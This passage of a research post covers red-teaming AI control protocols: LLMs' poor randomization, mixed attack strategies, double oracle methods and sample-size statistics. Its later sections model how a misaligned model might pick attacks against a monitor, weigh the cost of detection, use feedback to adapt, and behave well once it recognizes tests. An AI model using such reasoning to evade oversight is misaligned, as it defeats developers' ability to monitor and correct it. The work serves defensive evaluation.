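In one task, which required no strategy, the prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose one of them with a stated probability, which ranged from 1 to 99 percent. Each decision took place in a new conversation. Foster varied the letters and their order to cancel out any preference for a letter or a position.

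When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always picked the more likely letter. Across the eight unequal probabilities, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never picked the less likely one. Luna picked it in 6 of 960 decisions, whereas correct randomizing would have produced about 166. Nemotron picked it in 46 of 3,840, compared with an expected 666.

Qwen's average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choices more random, didn't make any of the three open-weight models match the stated probabilities.

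*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had reported the same pattern in eight earlier models. Asked for a "1" with 49 percent probability and a "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In another test, the models had to assign a piece of genetic data to one of two genes. They correctly worked out that they should choose the first gene 40 percent of the time, then almost always chose the second.

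Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer discourages models from varying their answers. Telling a model what probabilities to use can make the problem worse. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the target was a 70–30 split, or odds of 7 to 3. The model favored its top answer by about 665 to 1 when it wasn't told the probabilities, and by about 2.5 million to 1 when it was.

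In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, and told them to pick each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit them. Against an inspector that picks uniformly at random, an attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time. An attacker who always chose the server each model inspected least would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

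More capable models aren't necessarily better at randomizing. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) gave models 448 random-sampling problems and checked whether 100 answers to each could plausibly have come from the correct distribution. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15 percent of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5 percent, while a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters passed on about 18 percent. No model passed on more than 40 percent. Reasoning helped somewhat on these problems, unlike in Foster's task.

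### Models that can see their earlier choices

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row while seeing a list of its previous choices. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time. But they did this by switching letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. In the filter example, an attacker who switched that often would succeed only 1 to 20 percent of the time against a defender who expected a switch.

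Gemma and Qwen treated the probabilities as quotas. When the stated probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while random draws would give that split in only about 12 of 48. At one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. The other four models mostly kept choosing the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal.

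Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers at once. The first answer was almost always the more likely option, and later answers compensated for this.

Filling quotas does no harm against a fixed defense and can improve coverage, but it becomes a problem once the defender uses the resulting pattern to predict the next attack.

### Adding a random number generator

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could use this number to make its choice, for example by picking the named letter whenever the number was below the stated probability. The models used the tool in nearly every decision and almost always applied a correct rule.

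Once something else supplied the randomness, the models could follow the probabilities, and their average errors fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0. That is about as accurate as possible with this many decisions, since even perfect randomizing would have given average errors of about 1.3 points for the open-weight models and 2.5 for the commercial ones.

### Choosing the right mixture

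Foster's other task was a game in which the models had to choose the probabilities themselves. One player, Row, does better when the two choices match, and the other, Column, does better when they don't. The experiment varied Row's prize for one of the matches. The table shows one version, with prizes in dollars and Row's listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
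| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Row should play Top half the time, because Column then averages $15 from either choice. This would be true even if the $80 prize were larger. Column should play Left only one time in eight, because Row then averages $18.75 from either choice.

When they reasoned without the random number tool, the models played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of decisions at this prize ratio. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of people chose Top. A Column player who knew this could always play Right and earn nearly $20 a round.

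Many of the models could apply the theory. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, and all of them worked out equilibrium probabilities, with a few mistakes by Haiku, but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

The tool helped less here because the models could decide whether to use it and what probabilities to apply. Foster measured how predictable they remained by using half of each model's replies to pick an opponent's best action and the other half to calculate how much that action earned. The table shows the opponent's gain over its equilibrium earnings, averaged over all versions of the game.

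| Model | Decisions using the tool when Row's prize was raised | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna could be due to chance. Luna's figure is almost the same as Qwen's, but it is based on a quarter as many decisions.

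Gemma and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Gemma usually did not use the tool once the larger prize made one action look attractive. Nemotron used it nearly every time but chose the wrong probabilities. In the version shown above, it played Left as Column about 31 percent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 percent.

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, had found the same split in a much smaller model. When Silva asked it to play the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies, the model chose heads 82 percent of the time. It could write code that tossed a fair coin, but it wrote the same code after Silva changed the payoffs so that it should have played heads one time in five.

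Foster's prompt described a one-time decision and didn't tell the models to randomize or maximize their earnings. Choosing one action doesn't lower earnings against an opponent who can't predict it, so the game shows what these models do by default rather than the best they can do. Gu and colleagues did warn the models about an adaptive attacker in their prompt, but the models were still easy to exploit.

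An opponent can also learn from other copies of the same model. Without the tool, two copies of a model playing Row with the same prompt made the same choice at least 83 percent of the time in nearly every case. A defender who can run the attacker's model could therefore predict many of its choices before the first attack.

### Base and aligned models

Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. Each model played against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply to the most likely move.

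In rock-paper-scissors, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 34 percent of rounds and lost 49 percent, while Meta's aligned version won 17 percent and lost 67 percent. In a hiding game where a random player would escape about 86 percent of the time, the base model escaped 76 percent of the time and Meta's aligned version 31 percent. The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

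Gu and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models for a random digit. An aligned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gave the same digit about 66 percent of the time, while its base version gave no digit more than 14 percent of the time. Like the narrowing of trained attackers, this suggests that training models toward preferred answers makes their answers less varied.

Using a base model wouldn't solve the problem, because the base models still lost more rounds than a random player would. They are also worse at following instructions, and a red team needs an attacker that follows them.

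### Drawing attacks outside the model

A model left to vary its own attacks is not playing a mixed strategy, even if its attacks look varied. To use a real one, a red team should take the choice of attack away from the model:

1. Set the probability of each attack, using a table of success rates if one is available.
2. Have an ordinary program draw a random number and select the attack.
3. Give the model only the selected attack to carry out.

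This works for learning algorithms such as EXP3 too, because a program can make each draw.

Letting the model write and run its own randomizing code is less reliable. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the code usually set no seed, the starting value that determines a generator's sequence. The system running the code seemed to start from the same seed each time, so runs repeated the same result. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped only when they followed the instruction, and runs at almost the same moment could still favor certain numbers. Models that had to make up a seed favored some seeds over others. Gu and colleagues suggest using a generator that keeps its state between requests.

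Some researchers are trying to get language models to randomize without a random number generator. One method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and convert it into a choice. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated patterns in these strings bias the results, and proposes a series of arithmetic steps to reduce the bias. This could be useful for a model that has no tools, but a red team can use a generator.

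## How to build red teams for AI control

Developers of an AI control protocol need to know how often a model working against them could cause harm that the protocol fails to stop. If the protocol doesn't change between testing and use, this rate depends on the best attack available to the model.

Suppose a red team tries ten attacks, of which nine succeed 1 percent of the time and one succeeds 60 percent. Choosing among them at random gives an average success rate of 6.9 percent, but a model that always used the strongest attack would succeed 60 percent of the time. The average can also rank protocols wrongly. A protocol that let each of the ten attacks succeed 7 percent of the time would have a slightly worse average but a far better worst case, 7 percent against 60 percent.

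A mixture of attacks is useful when the developers choose the protocol expecting certain attacks, or revise it after seeing results. They will probably fix the weakness behind the 60 percent attack first, and an attacker who relied on that attack alone would then have no working attack.

Whether randomizing attacks helps also depends on which decisions the developers make before an attack arrives. Wen and colleagues model red teaming as a game in which the defender sees each prompt before answering, and they look for a defender who answers every prompt as well as possible. Randomizing can't help against such a defender, who never has to guess. A monitor in a control protocol also reads work before judging it, but the developers choose the monitor's training, instructions and alarm threshold in advance. The relevant game is therefore between attacks and whole versions of the protocol.

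### The double oracle method

Nobody can list every possible attack and every version of a protocol, but a red team could use the double oracle method, which starts with a small table of options and adds only those that turn out to matter. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for large zero-sum games. An oracle is any procedure that finds a best reply.

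1. Choose a few attacks and a few versions of the protocol, and measure how often each attack succeeds against each version.
2. Solve this small game to get the best mixture for each side.
3. Search for the attack that does best against the defender's mixture.
4. Search for the version of the protocol that does best against the attacker's mixture.
5. Add the results of both searches to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither search finds an improvement.

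The earlier game with two attacks and two settings, which had a value of 36.7 percent, can serve as the starting table. In the first round, the developers find a third version of the protocol that holds both attacks to 15 percent, while the red team finds no better attack. The value of the game drops to 15 percent, and the developers' best strategy is to use the third version every time.

In the second round, the red team runs an adaptive search against the third version and finds attack C, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. Adding it raises the value to 28 percent. If neither side can improve on this, the method stops with the following result.

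| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Attacker's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| Attack B | 70% | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Attack C | 10% | 5% | 60% | 29% |
| *Defender's probability* | 20% | 40% | 40% | |

Attack C came from an adaptive search, but the red team can now reuse it as a simple attack. Alone, it guarantees only a 5 percent success rate, less than A or B. Adding it to the mixture nearly doubles the success rate the attacker can guarantee, though A and B still account for 71 percent of attempts. This is why simple and adaptive attacks belong in one pool. An attacker that adapts during a test can also have a row in the table, since its whole rule for adapting counts as one option.

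The two searches also show how close the method is to finishing. The value of the game is at least what the attacker's current mixture achieves against the defender's best reply, and at most what the best attack achieves against the defender's current mixture of versions. The game is solved when these two limits meet. After the first round above, they were 15 and 36.7 percent.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method by planning routes for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors. With 328 possible sensor placements, the method took 47 rounds and about 8 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds.

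*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) reports that the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even for enormous games, but that some games take exponentially many. In one example, each player names a number. The higher number wins, and winning by exactly one scores double. The best strategy is to name the highest number allowed, but the best reply to the numbers tried so far is never more than one above the highest of them, so the algorithm climbs one step at a time. A red team could progress just as slowly if each new attack only just beat the latest patch.

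A bigger difficulty is that red teams can't compute exact best replies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) replaces them with attackers and defenders trained by reinforcement learning, so the proof that the method reaches an equilibrium no longer applies. A better attack may exist even if the red team's search doesn't find one, so the upper limit on the value is only as reliable as the search.

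The searches can also focus too narrowly on recent opponents. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which has language models write programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors, notes that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program. The next program may then do very well against that opponent but badly against the rest. A red team should therefore keep old attacks in the pool and test each new protocol version against all of them.

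*Online Double Oracle* (2021) points out that the basic method doesn't exploit an opponent who departs from equilibrium, so a red team with an exact solution still has to search for the worst attack. For example, if the developers freeze version 3, the mixture in the table succeeds 28 percent of the time, while attack C succeeds 60 percent of the time.

### Building a set of attacks automatically

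When the protocol is frozen and the red team has a limited budget, it needs attacks that complement one another. Suppose attack X breaks 40 of 100 tasks, attack Y breaks 35 and attack Z breaks 20. If X already breaks 30 of Y's tasks but none of Z's, Z is the better second attack, because it adds 20 new tasks and Y adds only five.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) applies this reasoning to image classifiers. Its method, AutoAE, builds a union of attacks. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of computing steps that together break the most additional images per step. It stops when no addition helps or the budget runs out.

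The loss from choosing one attack at a time is limited because the number of new images an attack would add never increases as the set grows. Liu, Peng and Tang use this property to prove that, on the classifier and images used to build the set, its success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best rate possible with the same number of steps.

AutoAE built two sets of attacks from 11 candidates, using two classifiers that were no longer among the best. When run unchanged on 45 leading defenses, the sets did at least as well as earlier combinations of attacks on all but one, and on 29 they gave the lowest robust accuracy yet recorded. Many of the improvements were tiny, often less than 0.1 percentage points. For red teams, the more useful finding is that sets built on weak defenses also worked on stronger ones that weren't used to build them.

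AutoAE can only choose among the attacks it is given, so a red team would still need people or adaptive search to find new ones. It also assumes that the defense doesn't change. The double oracle method suits a defense that developers revise, because it accounts for their best replies.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a red team runs one attack 300 times and it never succeeds. If the attack's true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^300, which is less than 5 percent when p is above about 1 percent. A common shortcut sets the 95 percent upper limit on p at 3/n after n runs without a success. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial, and notes that it also works for subgroups of patients.

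If the red team instead splits the 300 runs evenly over ten attacks, each attack gets 30 runs, and the upper limit on its success rate is about 10 percent. The runs still show that the average success rate is below about 1 percent, but the average would be 1 percent if one attack succeeded 10 percent of the time and the other nine never did. Bringing the limit down to 1 percent for every attack takes 299 runs each, or 2,990 in total.

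The highest of the ten limits is also a valid 95 percent limit for the worst attack, because it can be too low only if the worst attack's own limit is too low. But to be 95 percent sure that none of the ten limits is too low, the red team would have to raise each one from about 10 to about 16 percent.

When some attacks succeed, the highest observed success rate tends to be higher than the true worst case. If ten attacks each had a true success rate of 10 percent and the red team ran each one 30 times, the highest observed rate would average about 19 percent by luck. The red team should therefore rerun the attack with the highest rate on new tasks and report that result.

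Random draws are an inefficient way to test every family of attacks. If there are ten equally likely families, it takes about 29 draws on average to see all of them once:

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3.

If a red team draws attacks at random from ten equally likely families, there is a 37 percent chance that 30 draws will miss at least one family. Running three attacks from each family also takes 30 runs and misses none. When the probabilities are unequal, random draws can take much longer to cover every family, since a family with a 1 percent probability takes 100 draws on average to appear once.

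If the protocol is frozen, the red team can evaluate a mixture without drawing attacks at random. It can run each attack a set number of times to measure its success rate, then calculate the success rate of any mixture as a weighted average. It needs random draws, made by an external randomizer, only when the defense can react during the test.

### What a clean result is worth

The number of runs isn't the only thing that determines how much a clean result shows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how often a test would find a failure in an unsafe system and in an acceptably safe one. Call these probabilities q₁ and q₀. If n independent tests find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

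((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If a skilled attacker would break an unsafe protocol 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the protocol is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts would all have to fail to provide the same evidence, if each had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking an unsafe protocol and a 0.05 percent chance of breaking a safe one. This is a strong reason to include adaptive attackers in a red team, even if the model itself would have no chance to adapt.

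A high success rate isn't enough, however, because an attacker who breaks safe and unsafe protocols equally often provides no evidence about which kind the developers have. Red teams can check for this by attacking two protocols, one with a planted weakness and one they have good reason to trust.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Kaur notes that a model might recognize the tests and decide once to behave well in all of them. Thousands of clean runs would then show little more than the result of that one decision. In a control test, the red team can reduce this problem by instructing the model to attack or by supplying the attacks itself.

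### Discovery and repair

Red teams also find weaknesses for developers to fix. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that repeated testing and repair can eventually remove every weakness from a finite list of N. The proof assumes that every round of testing has a chance of at least ε of finding each remaining weakness, that developers repair whatever the tests find, and that later updates don't undo earlier repairs. The expected number of rounds is then at most N/ε.

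Trained attackers can easily fail to give every tactic a minimum chance of being used, because they tend to lose variety and drop tactics that would still work. A randomized mixture with fixed probabilities keeps trying them. Suppose a red team spends 90 percent of its rounds on a trained attacker and 10 percent on a uniform mixture of ten attack families, one of which exposes a particular weakness half the time. Even if the trained attacker never uses that family, each round has at least a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the weakness, so the expected wait is no more than 200 rounds.

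Majumdar and Chavan warn that having a method available isn't enough if the red team uses it less and less. For example, if a method has a 10 percent chance of finding a weakness in the first month and that chance halves every month, the chance of ever finding the weakness is less than 20 percent.

The number of attacks each repair stops also makes a large difference. Suppose a system has 100 successful attacks in ten equal families, and each round tests one attack at random. Repairing everything takes about 519 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack that was found, but about 29 if each repair stops the whole family, since testing then only has to reach every family once.

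To check that repairs last, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless inputs that it must allow. Without the harmless inputs, a protocol that blocked everything would pass. They add that one successful retest proves little when a system behaves partly at random, so developers should state what failure rate they accept and run enough tests to support it.

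The paper also asks when testing and repair would deter an attacker altogether. The developer first commits to a rate m of finding weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and a rate μ of repairing them after an attack has succeeded. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to spend looking for a weakness. Searching isn't worthwhile if

mμ ≥ vr/c,

where v is the attacker's benefit for each unit of time that an exploit keeps working, r is how quickly effort leads to a discovery, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. If mμ is below this threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

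With a threshold of 4 and both rates equal to 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling either rate lowers this to 29 percent, and doubling the repair rate also halves how long each successful attack lasts. These values only illustrate the model, which Majumdar and Chavan haven't fitted to data on real attacks.

Finding weaknesses and repairing them can substitute for each other in the threshold only because the attacker's benefit builds up over time. If a misaligned model could do all its damage in one action, repairing the weakness afterward would be too late. A developer worried about that kind of harm should put much more weight on finding weaknesses before deployment.

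### Errors larger than the differences being measured

Many published results are too noisy to show whether one attack or protocol is better than another. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent. A study of this size could easily miss a 10-point difference between a mixture and an adaptive attacker. Small tests can still detect large differences, such as between success rates of 1 and 60 percent.

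Technical details can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and character filtering, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. They also compared two automated judges on more than five million answers and found that, for some attacks, the measured success rate differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the judge. They recommend using more than one judge and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defense.

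The judge's mistakes are especially misleading when attackers have different numbers of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes. An attack that never works would appear to succeed on 1 percent of tasks with one attempt per task and on 63 percent with 100. A union of many attacks or a persistent adaptive attacker can therefore look strong just because it gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate.

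A defense called R2D2 shows why red teams should hold some attacks back. Its developers trained it against GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters likely to make a model begin its answer with a particular phrase. The training also protected it fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same kind of phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the prompt in ordinary words. If the developers had tested it only on relatives of GCG, they would have overestimated how well its protection generalized.

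### A recommended test plan

A red team could combine these ideas in the following plan.

1. Group the attacks by the weakness they exploit, and withhold several groups from the developers.
2. Before seeing any results, record the tasks, the number of attempts per task, the judge and the probabilities in the mixture.
3. Run every family by quota against the current protocol, recording both successes and detections.
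4. Give an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the protocol and a large budget, and add its best attacks to the pool.
5. Rerun the strongest attack on tasks that played no part in finding it.
6. Let the developers revise the protocol. Then test the new version against the whole pool, the withheld families and a new adaptive search.
7. Add the results to the table of attacks and versions, and solve it to get the mixture for the next round.

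Fixing the probabilities in advance prevents the red team from choosing the conclusion. In the example with ten attacks, someone who set the probabilities after seeing the results could report any average from 1 to 60 percent. Before a table of results exists, giving each family equal probability is a reasonable start. Giving each prompt equal probability would favor the family with the most variants.

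The withheld families show whether a revision fixed a weakness or only blocked the attacks the developers had seen. If the attack success rate falls from 40 to 5 percent for the known families but only from 40 to 35 percent for the withheld ones, the revision mostly blocks the known attacks. After the developers have seen the results for a withheld family, it belongs with the known ones, and the red team needs a new one to withhold.

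The red team should report the average, worst and union results separately, because they measure different things. A single figure would make readers more likely to compare unlike measures, a problem Chouldechova and colleagues warn about. The table gives all three results for the example with ten attacks.

| Figure | Result | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the mixture | 6.9% | How an unpredictable attacker would do against this version |
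| Worst single attack | 60% | How safe the protocol is if it stays the same |
| Union of all ten attacks | 60–69% | How many tasks have a weakness that needs repair |

The union's exact value depends on how much the attacks overlap. The union also gives the attacker up to ten attempts per task, which the red team should state next to the figure. The average comes from one version of the protocol, so it isn't the mixture's guarantee.

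### A model with few attempts and much to lose

One objection to this plan is that a real misaligned model, unlike a red team, might get only a few attempts, learn little from them, and lose any chance of succeeding later if caught. Tests with adaptive attackers that make hundreds of attempts without consequences would then exaggerate the danger.

Having few attempts makes it hard for a model to learn during deployment. A model with one attempt can't learn from the result, and even a good learning algorithm has almost no useful guarantee after 50 attempts. A model with few attempts also can't try every attack in a large set. But with one attempt, it should still use the attack with the highest estimated chance of success unless the developers have prepared for that choice, so having few attempts doesn't by itself make a randomized mixture the best option.

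The red team shouldn't be limited to a few attempts while it looks for attacks, because it may need thousands of runs to find the single attempt that would work best. A capable model might find the same attack by reasoning or from published descriptions of similar protocols. The red team's adaptive search stands in for that preparation as well as for learning during deployment.

Attackers that learn also do worse when they get little feedback, which can favor a mixture. In the study by McMahan and colleagues, the robot had only one trip and couldn't detect the sensors, which its opponent had placed to catch it. Its best plan was to choose randomly among several routes, with calculated probabilities. McMahan and colleagues note that the same approach works if the robot detects a sensor only when it has already lost. A model that finds out about a monitor only when it is caught would be in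 much the same position.

If the robot could check whether a route was watched before taking it, the plan would no longer be optimal. A model that can safely test how a monitor reacts would likewise benefit from adapting its attacks to what it learns. The red team should therefore find out what feedback the protocol gives, such as visible refusals, delays or changes in permissions, and give its attackers the same information in one of its tests.

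Having much to lose makes the model more cautious, which can change which attack is the most dangerous. Suppose attack X succeeds 60 percent of the time and is caught the other 40 percent. Attack Y succeeds 20 percent of the time, is caught 5 percent of the time, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If a success is worth 1 to the model and being caught costs it L, the expected payoffs are

- attack X: 0.6 − 0.4L
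- attack Y: 0.2 − 0.05L

The model's best option is X if L is below about 1.14, Y if L is between 1.14 and 4, and no attack at all if L is above 4. A red team that recorded only success rates would never consider Y, although a cautious model might choose it. The test plan therefore records detections as well.

High stakes also discourage an AI from exploring or using a broad mixture of attacks, because every failed attempt may expose it and trying several families of attacks gives the developers examples of each. The AI might still choose its one attack at random from a few good ones. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attackers are easier to deter when searching for an attack takes more effort, but that effort is not a penalty for being caught.

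Developers can't be sure how much, if at all, a model would mind being caught. A company may also run thousands of copies at once, so a few attempts per copy can add up to many overall. The red team should therefore report results for both an unconstrained attacker and a constrained one that has limited attempts, gets realistic feedback and stops when first detected. If the protocol is safe only against the constrained attacker, developers need separate evidence that the same limits will apply to the real model.
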